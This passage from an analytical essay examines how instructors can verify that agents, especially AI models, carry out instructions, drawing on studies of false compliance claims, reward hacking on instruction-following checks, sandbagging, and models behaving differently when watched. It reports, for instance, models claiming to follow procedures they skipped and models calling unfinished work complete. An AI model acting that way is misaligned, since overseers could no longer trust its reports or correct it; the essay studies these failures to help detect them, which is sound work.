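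This works only if the agent uses the same reference each time. An agent that starts a new conversation after a crash, with no memory of the first attempt, may create a new reference and pay twice, so it should store the reference before it sends the first instruction. The bank also has to keep its list for as long as the agent might try again. The remedy doesn't help with a false pass, because an agent that wrongly believes it has paid won't send the instruction again.

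Sometimes an instructor can make an action idempotent by rewording the instruction. An agent that carries out "Add 5 grams of chlorine to the tank" ten times will make the water unpleasant or unsafe. "Bring the chlorine up to half a milligram per litre" is idempotent, but the agent needs a working meter to follow it. An instruction to set something to a given level can also cause trouble if a repeat arrives late. If someone lowers the heating after an agent has set it to 20 degrees, a delayed second attempt will turn it up again.

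It can be hard to tell from an agent's actions whether it is retrying a failed action or repeating one that worked. In the AppWorld records, Advani found that repeated attempts to place a shopping order were typical of runs in which the agent honestly reported failure. He takes this as a sign that the agent had noticed something was wrong. But a list of attempts doesn't show whether an earlier order went through. If one did, the next attempt may have bought the same goods again.

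Programming agents are less vulnerable to this error because they can reread their code and leave it alone. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with two models on 100 chains by telling the agents at random that correct work had failed and asking them to repair it. The work still passed its tests after about 98 per cent of these needless repairs. At that rate, needless repairs would break an average of about 0.04 requests in a chain of 20 if one in ten correct submissions got a false alarm, and about 0.2 if half did. The results roughly fit these estimates. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, while rejecting half cancelled most of the benefit of telling the agents about their real mistakes.

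## Instructions whose fulfilment the instructor cannot observe

A homeowner tells a decorator to put a coat of white primer on a grey plaster wall before painting it. The decorator can see whether the primer is on. By the time the homeowner sees the wall, paint covers it, and an unprimed wall looks the same as a primed one until the paint starts to peel, perhaps years later. Here the instructor can't tell whether the task was done, whereas in the water tank example the agent couldn't tell whether it had succeeded.

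### Rewards that are the same either way

If the homeowner pays for a wall that looks well painted, the decorator earns the same with or without primer and saves an hour by skipping it. Economists call this moral hazard. Payment can depend only on what the instructor observes, so offering more money for a good-looking wall doesn't encourage the decorator to use primer, but a chance of getting caught does. Suppose skipping the primer saves the decorator 50 euros and the homeowner has a one in ten chance of catching it. Skipping it then loses the decorator money on average if getting caught costs more than 500 euros.

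Training an AI model on the judgements of a grader who reads only its final report creates the same problem. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at an audit open every file, that the other half open a few and guess the rest, and that graders approve 80 per cent of the reports of both kinds. Training then favours neither. But if one in twenty of the thorough attempts runs out of time and receives no reward, the average reward for thorough attempts falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If training makes each kind more common in proportion to its reward, the thorough share falls from 50 to 7 per cent after 50 rounds, even though graders approve finished reports of both kinds at the same rate.

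### The Compliance Gap study

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether AI models follow process instructions, which specify how to do something as well as what to produce. In the main experiment, each model had 50 files to check. It could open them one at a time or process them all with one call to a batch tool. Shin compared what the model wrote with its tool-call log, which the surrounding software records automatically.

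The six models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta and Mistral Small 24B. All date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind current models, so the figures may not describe how agents behave now. The table gives the percentage of files that each model opened individually, averaged over ten sessions for each wording.

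| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

With the default wording (first column), no model opened the files individually in any session. Yet at least 90 per cent of the time overall, the models claimed to have followed the procedure, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten sessions.

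The zeros don't necessarily show that the models disobeyed a clear instruction. "Check these files" doesn't forbid a batch call. Shin elsewhere describes the task as reading each file individually, but it isn't clear how explicitly the default sessions asked for this. When the wording ruled out batch reading, four of the six models complied for at least 90 per cent of the files. A single correction during the session also produced full compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. But GPT-4o ignored the explicit prohibition completely, and an instructor who reads only the replies wouldn't know which model to correct.

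Shin then took the batch tool away from three of the models. The average share of files they opened individually rose from 0 to 74.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100 per cent, but Llama reached only 24. The availability of an easy shortcut therefore explains much of the behaviour but not all of it.

Compliance also depended heavily on the kind of instruction. When Shin told the models to record a reason for each decision, as an audit trail, they complied 97 per cent of the time. When told to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, they complied 4 per cent of the time, even though this task had no batch tool. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards detailed, helpful-looking text, which an audit trail provides and prior masking doesn't. That fits the pattern, but the study didn't examine how the models were trained. A log also shows only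 that a model recorded a reason, not that the reason had anything to do with the decision.

Shin proves that when the training reward depends only on text, some of the policies that earn the highest reward follow the user's procedure better than others, and the reward doesn't distinguish them. This is weaker than the theorem Shin states, that a gap between promise and behaviour is inevitable under such a reward. We need a further reason to conclude that training will pick a worse policy, such as the time that thorough attempts take in the audit example. The 97 per cent figure illustrates that what earns approval sometimes coincides with what the user asked for.

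### What a judge can learn from the text

To test whether people could detect the gap, Shin asked volunteers to read the text from 29 sessions and sort them into genuine, false and partial compliance. The nine who had no information about the tool calls hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Even nine people guessing at random among three categories would also miss all 15 about one time in ten, because they would rarely produce five votes for the right category. Language models that read the same text were right 40 to 53 per cent of the time on average, and 60 per cent at best. Always answering "genuine" would have been right about 52 per cent of the time. A program that read the logs was right at least 95 per cent of the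 time.

Shin argues that no text-only judge, human or artificial, could ever do well. Write Y for the text, B for what the model did, and D for the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict:

D = B − E[B | Y],

where E[B | Y] is the best estimate of the behaviour given the text. Any judge who sees only the text has to base a verdict f(Y) on it. Shin concludes that the verdict contains no information about D:

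I(D; f(Y)) = 0.

The argument uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It implies that no reading of the text can extract more information about the behaviour than the text contains, but it doesn't determine how much the text contains. To conclude that the text contains none, Shin also assumes that D is statistically independent of Y.

This is a drastic assumption for a yes-or-no question. Shin planted errors in the files. Suppose that half of all sessions comply, and that 90 per cent of the compliant reports mention a certain planted error, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Let B be 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise. A report that mentions the error has a 75 per cent chance of being compliant, so D is either 0.25 or −0.75. A report that doesn't mention it has a 12.5 per cent chance, so D is either 0.875 or −0.125. The possible values of D depend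 on the text, which violates the assumption. The assumption can hold only if every report leaves the judge with the same probability of compliance, or if every report shows with certainty whether the session complied. In the cases of interest, then, the theorem assumes that the text is uninformative. Experiments are needed to find out how informative real reports are, and Shin's small one suggests that they weren't very informative.

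Shin points out that the result changes once the judge can read the log, because the verdict then no longer depends on the text alone. Shin recommends that companies keep such logs by default in regulated work. Whether an instructor can observe compliance therefore often depends on which records the instructor can see, not on the instruction. The log has to come from software that the agent can't alter, and even then it shows only that the agent opened a file, not that it paid attention to the contents. The planted errors help check for attention, since an agent that never mentions them probably didn't read carefully.

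### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who delegate work usually count on being able to judge things they couldn't have made themselves. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI researcher Jan Leike gives the example of choosing a smartphone, which is much easier than building one. He thinks AI alignment research is also easier to evaluate than to do. He allows for exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption.

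Computer science seems to support this view. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this evidence is selected, since NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Such programs are easy to write, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

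Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, replies that an instructor doesn't have to judge every possible program. An instructor who asks for a program that halts can reject one that is impossible to judge and ask for another. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller pile if the first is too close to six inches to judge without a precise instrument. As when a planner shrinks a robot's goal region, the instructor accepts only clear successes, even though this means rejecting some marginal ones. This works only if the agent can produce a success that is clear to the instructor, and a decorator can't make it more obvious that a painted wall was primed first.

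Wentworth replies that sending back doubtful work doesn't protect against work that raises no doubts. He describes bending his neck, without noticing, to see a badly placed screen. When his neck hurts later, it takes him some effort to work out why. A buyer can easily check that a chair is comfortable for a minute, but won't check for problems that never come to mind, and an agent that wants to deceive the buyer would look for those problems.

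Christiano replies that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, and that other AI systems can help point flaws out. He looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth isn't reassured, because if there were many flaws that people couldn't recognise even after an explanation, few people would know about them. Christiano thinks researchers can test this in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, someone who claims that a program is insecure can prove it by breaking in.

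Much of the disagreement is about how much a check has to accomplish. A reviewer who has an 80 per cent chance of noticing each flaw will almost certainly notice at least one of ten, but has only an 11 per cent chance of noticing them all. Noticing one is enough to send the work back or stop hiring a careless contractor, which is all that most everyday delegation needs, but it isn't enough when a single remaining flaw could be disastrous. Christiano's method is good at confirming that a particular flaw exists, but much worse at establishing that none is left.

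### Why a task is hard to verify

*benchmarking real work*, an essay on evaluating AI systems, calls a task more "fuzzy" the harder it is to evaluate. It distinguishes unclear goals from clear goals that are hard to check. The difference matters because more measurement can't clarify an unclear goal. We can further divide hard-to-verify tasks by what the instructor lacks.

| What makes verification hard | Example | Does more effort help? |
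|---|---|---|
| It is expensive | Counting every item in a large warehouse | Yes. Money pays for more people, and a random sample gives a good estimate. |
| It is slow | Seeing whether paint peels within ten years | Not much. Extra inspectors don't make the years pass faster, though older walls provide evidence. |
| The goal is ambiguous | Judging whether a document on company culture is good | Only after the instructor decides what "good" means. |
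| It takes an expert | Judging a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics | Yes, if the instructor can find an expert and recognise one. |
| No trace remains | Finding out whether the decorator primed a wall that has since burned down | No, unless somebody kept a record at the time. |

A task can be hard to check in several of these ways, and the remedy for one may not fix another. A company could survey its staff about the culture document every month for ten years and still not agree on whether it was good. People who lack expertise in a subject also often don't know which questions to ask about it. Someone who can't program can see that software runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could maintain it.

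Some tasks are hard to verify because the most informative test would cause the harm people want to avoid. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while a test in a petri dish is safe but may not predict the drug's effect in patients. Someone training an AI system to make money can move gradually from a simulated trading account to a small real one. For a system much more capable than people, the direct test of alignment would be to deploy it and observe its behaviour, and an unfavourable result might come too late to act on. More effort can improve the indirect tests, but nobody could safely calibrate them against the direct one.

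In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine plans to have AI agents do alignment research, including helping to estimate the probability that the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of those that remain are ones they miss.

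Suppose a body of research contains 15 mistakes of a kind that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time and 5 of a kind that they catch 10 per cent of the time. On average, reviewers catch 14 of the 20. If training eliminates each kind of mistake at the same rate at which reviewers catch it, an average of 1.5 of the first kind and 4.5 of the second remain, and reviewers catch 1.8 of these 6. The research has improved, and the number of uncaught mistakes has fallen from 6 to 4.2. But the share of mistakes that reviewers catch has dropped from 70 to 30 per cent, so a clean review means much less than it used to, and anyone who relies on the old rate will be overconfident. The problem would be worse if training taught agents to turn noticeable mistakes into subtle ones instead of avoiding them.

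Science has survived many errors of judgement because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. They doubt that alignment research can rely on the same process, because the experiment that exposes an error might be the deployment of a dangerous system.

### The hypothesis about checkable tasks

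An AI model might be able to do a task and still avoid doing it well, which researchers call sandbagging. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith hypothesizes that, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training methods to get a capable model to do a task if they can check whether it has done it and the model isn't vastly more intelligent than they are. His example is a computer that displays a blue banana only if somebody has hacked it. People who have no idea how to hack the computer can still see whether the banana is on the screen, and can reward the model when it is.

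One argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the necessary knowledge, so training only has to bring it out. Another is that training changes the model itself, so the model may not be able to keep its motives separate from what it does, as a spy can when co-operating with an employer while keeping other loyalties. The argument against the hypothesis is that training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. A model that hacks the computer in one attempt out of 1,000 gives its trainers about ten successes to reward in 10,000 attempts, but a model that deliberately fails every time gives them none. The trainers could demonstrate the task if they knew how to do it, but in this example they don't.

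A model that wanted to hide its ability would risk being caught, because it would have to guess which tasks people could already do, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Failing at one of those would reveal that it was holding back. Carlsmith notes that in this case the model's uncertainty, rather than the power of the training, would prevent the sandbagging. He is unsure whether the hypothesis is true.

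Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports only part of the claim that an instruction can't be reliably carried out if its fulfilment can't be verified. The hypothesis makes checkability sufficient for getting a capable model to do a task, whereas the claim makes it necessary. A model might do uncheckable tasks well, but trainers would have no direct way to correct it if it didn't. The range of checkable tasks can also grow, because if people can get a model to do every task they can check, they can have it help check others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith identifies the hard remaining cases as research that people can neither test by experiment nor check with formal methods, and considers learning to evaluate it one of the main conditions for automating alignment research safely.

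### How models perform on open-ended work

Karpathy describes the progress of language models as "jagged", with rapid gains on verifiable tasks such as mathematics and programming and slower gains on creative and strategic work. He thinks improvement on tasks that nobody can verify has to come from imitation or from generalisation, in which a skill learned on one kind of task carries over to another.

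Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how much carries over. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy received mathematics problems, and a program rewarded correct answers. Another received open-ended conversation prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its replies.

| | Mathematics problems solved (MATH500) | Programming problems solved (HumanEval) | Win rate in conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
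|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Trained on checked mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Trained on scored conversation | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Practice on verifiable problems improved the model's conversation, but left it only about half as good as direct practice did. More such practice may not close the gap, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many verifiable prompts reached only 30.3 per cent. More surprisingly, the copy trained on conversation did about as well at mathematics as the copy that had practised mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because the reward model has learned something about correct reasoning.

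Another language model produced the conversation scores by comparing pairs of answers, so the scores measure how appealing the answers were to that model. A reward model learns to predict what people find appealing, which gives the copy trained on it an advantage that may or may not reflect better answers. In another conversation test, the gap remained after a correction for length and formatting. This rules out the most obvious ways to make an answer more appealing without improving it, but not subtler ones.

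In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult research tasks. In his experience, the apparent quality of AI output was improving faster than its actual quality, especially where the work was hard to check. The models tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where it wasn't immediately obvious whether they had finished, and then describe the result as complete. Separate AI reviewers helped in straightforward cases, but persuasive write-ups sometimes fooled them, even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for.

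This is one user's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, on tasks harder than most people give them. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs can't check the answer, because commercial pressure mostly leads companies to fix problems that customers can see.

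Poor results on open-ended work can also conceal progress. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models from a three-year period were given the same research-reproduction task. Measuring in finer detail than success or failure showed that an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had developed steadily. The oldest models fell so far short that no check could have scored their work, which would have made the task look impossible to verify. Other tasks may seem unverifiable today only because no agent has come close to doing them.

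### Good motives

An agent can fulfil an instruction even if the instructor can't observe the result. A conscientious decorator primes the wall even if nobody will ever know. Likewise, an AI agent asked to open fifty files would reliably open them all without being checked, if it cared about doing what its instructor asked and had a method that works. When the instructor can't observe the result, success depends on the agent's motives, so the instructor has to find out what those are.

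*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes models that behave well in situations people can check from models that behave well for the right reasons, and so can be expected to behave well elsewhere too. People can't tell them apart by ordinary observation. Suppose a homeowner thinks a decorator is equally likely to be conscientious or an opportunist who always primes walls when watched but usually skips the primer otherwise. Watching him prime ten walls doesn't change the odds, since he would do so in either case. But if an opportunist primes one unwatched wall in five, and three secret checks all find primer, the odds that the decorator is conscientious rise from even to 125 to 1, provided he never suspected the checks.

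In the factory with the tilting tray, inspecting a part didn't change how it slid, so the inspected parts were good evidence about the rest. But an agent that can tell when somebody is checking may act differently when nobody is, so its observed behaviour may be poor evidence of its unobserved behaviour. One version of o3, for example, broke its promises far less often when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty.

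Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to become confident about behaviour that people can't evaluate directly. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict it, and the other is to help people evaluate the task itself, for example by breaking it into parts that are easier to judge. They regard both as open research problems. For instance, training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests might make it good at designing better ones, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model's scores wouldn't show it.

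An agent with good motives can help the instructor check the work by leaving evidence. The decorator could photograph the primed wall before painting it. But an opportunistic decorator who expected the homeowner to ask for a photograph could prime one corner and photograph only that corner.

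## Restating a goal so that it can be checked

A homeowner who expects the decorator to prime only one corner can ask for a photograph of the whole wall, taken before painting starts. This request is easier to check than "prime the wall properly", but the homeowner wants paint that stays on, and a photograph can't show whether the primer has bonded to the plaster. Most ways of making an instruction checkable similarly leave part of the goal unchecked.

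### The tank instruction in five stages

The instructor with the water tank began with "make the water safe to drink by noon". The table adds one detail at a time. (The upper limit, the number of samples and the sampling times are only illustrations.)

| Added detail | New wording | Failure it removes | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "Add chlorine until the meter shows enough" | The agent and the instructor disagree about what "safe" means | Poisons, and parasites that survive chlorine |
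| Threshold | "0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre, thirty minutes after dosing" | The agent stops too early or adds far too much | Safe water with a reading outside these limits |
| Sampling points | "in each of five samples from random places" | The agent treats only the water beside the probe | Water that nobody samples |
| Deadline | "with all readings taken between 11:30 and 11:45" | The agent relies on an old reading or reports too late | Anything that happens after 11:45 |
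| Unknown results | "If a reading is missing or the water is cloudy, report 'unknown'" | The agent guesses and reports a success | A definite answer by noon |

The first change loses the most, because it replaces a goal about people's health with one about chlorine. The later changes make the chlorine reading more trustworthy, but the goal still doesn't cover the poisons and parasites.

Random sampling is good at detecting large failures. If half the tank has no chlorine, the chance that all five samples miss that half is only about 3 per cent. If a tenth of the tank has none, the chance of missing it is 59 per cent, and the instructor would need 29 samples to bring that below 5 per cent. Taking more samples also makes a properly treated tank more likely to fail the check. If each reading in such a tank has a 2 per cent chance of being too low, the tank will fail about 10 per cent of the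 time with five samples and about 44 per cent of the time with 29.

The last change is useful only if everyone knows what to do when the agent reports "unknown". For drinking water, the sensible default is not to drink it. The instructor should also avoid docking the agent's pay for a failure but not for an unknown result, because that gives the agent a reason to leave out a reading.

The instructor can keep some of the original wish by stating the purpose next to the test: "so that people can safely drink the water at noon". An agent that finds a dead rat in the tank then has a reason to report it, even though all five readings are fine. No meter can show whether the agent took the purpose seriously, so this part of the instruction still depends on the agent's judgement and motives.

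### Keeping only what a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) made this trade deliberately in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, which introduces IFEval, a test of how well language models follow instructions. They point out that it is unclear what counts as following an instruction such as "write with a funny tone". IFEval therefore scores only "verifiable instructions", which a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning AI at least three times. The test has 25 types of verifiable instruction and 541 prompts.

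One prompt asks for a funny name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. One response gave the name "Timey-Wimey 5:28". The program can check whether the response repeats the request, but it doesn't check whether the name is funny.

Even these simple checks make mistakes. If a model has to end an email with a certain sentence and puts that sentence in bold, the symbols that mark bold type can make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser check that also tries the response without such symbols, without its first line and without its last line, and accepts it if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's score from 76.9 to 79.3 per cent of prompts, but the increase doesn't show how many of the extra passes were genuine, since a response that exceeds its word limit could pass only because the program removed a line.

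By 2025, IFEval could no longer distinguish well between leading models. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, report that many of them scored above 80 per cent. On IFBench, a new test with 58 other kinds of checkable instruction, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the 25 published types, learning those instead of the general skill. Some of the drop may also be due to the difficult instructions deliberately included in IFBench.

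What IFEval left out matters more when developers train models on such checks. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. Its score rose from 81 to 92 per cent on IFEval and from 26 to 45 per cent on IFBench, but its win rate in a test of open-ended conversation fell from 34 to 21 per cent. Their example is a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Models trained on the checks tend to prioritise the rule over the recipe, while many other models do the opposite.

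*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in much newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a good explanation. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", and the program gave this full marks. Three other language models rated the first answer 9.3 out of 10 and the second 2.0.

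Yoon and colleagues tried to make training take the request into account again without using a judge. They calculated how likely the original model, from before this training, would have been to write a given response if it had seen only the request. A reply of five bare numbers is an unlikely answer to most questions. But when they simply rewarded likelihood, models learned to repeat predictable phrases. Their method, CALIF, therefore sets two limits from the likelihoods of two responses by the original model, one written with the added rule and one without it. A response that satisfies at least part of the rule earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls between the limits, and no bonus if its likelihood is above the upper one.

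| Average over five set-ups of small models | Rules satisfied (out of 100) | Quality of the answer (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Trained on the rules alone | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.6 | 4.6 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but lost more than half of the improvement in following rules. Some of that improvement may have had little value if models achieved it by hardly answering. The quality scores come from another language model, so they are also a proxy.

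### Goals that an agent can finish

An instructor can limit how much there is to do instead of changing what an agent measures. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI system can satisfy as fully as possible within a limited region of space and time, using limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

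An agent told to "fill the cauldron to at least 90 per cent by one o'clock" will keep pouring if it maximises its chance of success, even though the instruction looks like a task, with a place, a threshold and a deadline. Bostrom's agent keeps counting its ten paperclips for the same reason. Arbital's solution is to add a second threshold, on the agent's confidence. The agent may carry out any plan that has at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron, and then it has nothing more to do.

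The instructor now accepts up to a 5 per cent chance of failure, but the new wording still permits too much, because flooding the whole workshop also has a more than 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. To rule this out, the instructor must also restrict side effects.

In Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky illustrates how hard this is with an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. An agent could paint everything pink to be sure it doesn't miss a car. It could also use cheaper white paint and shine pink light on it. The designers might tell it to change as little else as possible, but an agent that pursues this as hard as it can might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so they don't notice their cars are pink.

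Yudkowsky would prefer an agent that does the job, keeps side effects reasonably small and then stops. He calls this mild optimization and lists it as an unsolved problem. A confidence threshold alone doesn't achieve it, because an agent that accepts any good-enough plan might accept a plan to make itself optimize without limit.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why people might want to build AI systems that only carry out bounded tasks. Such a system can ask its user questions along the way and needs only as much power as its tasks require. It may also be easier to describe the goal of curing cancer without killing patients or causing other harm than to describe everything people value.

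The drawback is that people have to choose the tasks and work out how they serve longer-term aims. In the discussion below the page, Paul Christiano objects that this adds little safety and would soon become impractical, because people would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. He favours systems that predict what instructions people would give. Yudkowsky replies that getting an AI system to make a burrito with few side effects is plausibly much easier than getting it to predict what people would think of the long-term consequences. Choosing the task takes no effort for a single tank of water. A city that wants safe water for fifty years would have to issue a great many such orders, and fulfilling all of them wouldn't guarantee that the reservoir still had water at the end.

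### Holding back part of the description

Machine-learning researchers test whether a model has learned a general pattern by holding back some examples during training. If the model also does well on those, it probably hasn't just memorised the rest. One proposal applies this idea to plans. The instructor describes the goal in more detail than necessary, including what the result should look like, how a good plan would reach it and what should happen afterwards. The planner works from only part of this description. If its plan also matches the rest, this is good evidence the plan is sound, because the planner wasn't aiming for those features. If the plan violates any of them, the agent stops and the instructor rewrites the goal.

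Suppose the instructor asks for a reading of half a milligram per litre, using as little chlorine as possible, and holds back the requirement that the far end of the tank also contain chlorine. The planner proposes pouring 5 milligrams beside the probe. This plan satisfies the instruction but violates the held-back requirement, so the agent stops before treating any water.

The test becomes weaker each time the instructor uses it, because each retry gives a bad plan another chance to pass. If the held-back features miss one bad plan in ten, and every rewritten instruction still leads to a bad plan, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten plans will pass. The instructor should therefore investigate why the first plan failed instead of adjusting the wording until one passes. Richard Feynman described a similar attitude among the people who checked the Space Shuttle's software.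 A separate group tested the finished program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. By 1986 they had found only about six.

The main objection is that a capable planner that knows its plan will be tested would treat the held-back features as another obstacle, and could try to guess them or interfere with the test. A suggested repair is to give the agent the goal "carry out the instruction if it is correctly written, and otherwise shut down". The agent works out which plan it would make if it cared only about the instruction and knew nothing about the test, then compares that plan with the held-back features to find out whether it should continue. This goal is meant to give the agent a reason to keep the result accurate, just as a patient has a reason not to tamper with a medical test that will determine the treatment.

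A critic of this repair points out that patients want accurate results because they want to be healthy. The agent would need a similar reason to care whether the instruction matched what people really wanted, and designers can't assume it has one. If it prefers some plans to others and can compare all of them with shutting down, there will be cases where it prefers one result of the test and has a reason to bring it about. The repair avoids this only if the agent treats whether the instruction is correct as something it can't influence, like a fact about the past. Building that belief into an advanced system may be very difficult.

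Held-back features can also stop good plans. If the instructor holds back "the agent uses about 5 grams of chlorine", the agent will stop when it finds a better method that uses ultraviolet light. Holding back "all parts of the tank are free of harmful bacteria" wouldn't cause this problem. Instructors can therefore avoid most of the loss by holding back only what they want, not what they merely expect. But what they want, such as a tank free of harmful bacteria, may again be hard to check.

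### Moving the check closer to the outcome

Sometimes a different signal solves the problem without changing the goal. A comment on Yudkowsky's page describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to put a block into a slot. The robot judged success through its cameras and ended up placing the block where it only appeared to be in the slot. According to the comment, the researchers fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its own joints.

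*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared sources of evidence in a small pilot experiment. An AI agent repeatedly edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. The visitors were a simulation, which calculated sign-ups from four features: a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent couldn't see the simulation. After each edit, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep the change.

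The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups did not rise in 56 per cent of them. The site started with about 33 sign-ups.

| Basis for the decision | Unhelpful edits accepted | Helpful edits accepted | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 77 |
| A stronger model's reading of the site and the edits | 40% | 63% | 87 |
| The simulated sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113 |

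The scores in the last row are perfect by design, because this evaluator accepted every edit that raised sign-ups and rejected the rest. In the more informative middle row, the stronger model received the full text of the site, every change and a warning that decorative additions can do harm. It still accepted a new banner and a list of benefits that made the page larger and reduced sign-ups by 23. Its input showed what each edit did to the site, but not how the simulated visitors would react.

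Park and Choi then set a goal that the evaluators could check by reading the site. The site had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. With this goal, the stronger model made no mistakes. When the agent's own claims were used to accept edits, half of those edits still achieved nothing, so a checkable goal helps only if the evaluator reads the site.

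This doesn't show that a checklist is better for a site owner, whose goal isn't to have 40 to 80 words on the website. Counting sign-ups also leaves out part of the owner's goal. In one round, the agent removed the step in which users confirm their email address. The simulation counted this as an improvement, but the stronger model sensibly rejected it because it would let in unverified sign-ups.

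The pilot used one agent model and three runs of six rounds for each evaluator. The 40 per cent in the table is four edits out of ten. Park and Choi also chose how strongly each feature affected sign-ups, and another choice would have produced different error rates. The results are better evidence that a judge can fail for lack of information than they are of how often this happens.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested whether letting agents check the final state of a task reduces wrong final claims. Some of the tools gave false reports, such as announcing success when nothing had changed. Agents did each task with and without access to the check. Over 144 matched pairs of runs, access reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough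 to avoid these mistakes. Wang created the faults on purpose, mostly in artificial environments, so the figures don't indicate how often agents need such a check in ordinary use.

Wang also tested tools designed to make it safe to repeat an action after a lost reply, just as a unique reference prevents a repeated payment request from being charged twice. These tools reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points, and they don't require the instructor to restate the goal.

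### When false alarms do more harm than good

A better check can still make an agent less reliable if the agent responds to false alarms by spoiling correct work. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a simple model of an agent that checks and repairs each step before going on to the next. Let p be the chance that a step is correct before the check. The other quantities are:

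- c, the catch rate: the chance that the check flags a wrong step
- r, the fix rate: the chance that the agent then repairs it
- f, the false-alarm rate: the chance that the check flags a correct step
- b, the breakage rate: the chance that the agent's needless repair spoils it

After checking and repair, the chance that the step is correct is

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The first term covers correct steps that survive, and the second covers wrong steps that the agent repairs. The chance of getting n steps right in a row is p′ⁿ. Checking helps only when (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb.

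For example, an agent might get 95 per cent of steps right, with a catch rate of 80 per cent, a fix rate of 75 per cent and a breakage rate of 50 per cent.

| | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|
| No checking | 60% |
| Checking, no false alarms | 82% |
| Checking, 1% false alarms | 78% |
| Checking, 6.3% false alarms | 60% |
| Checking, 10% false alarms | 50% |

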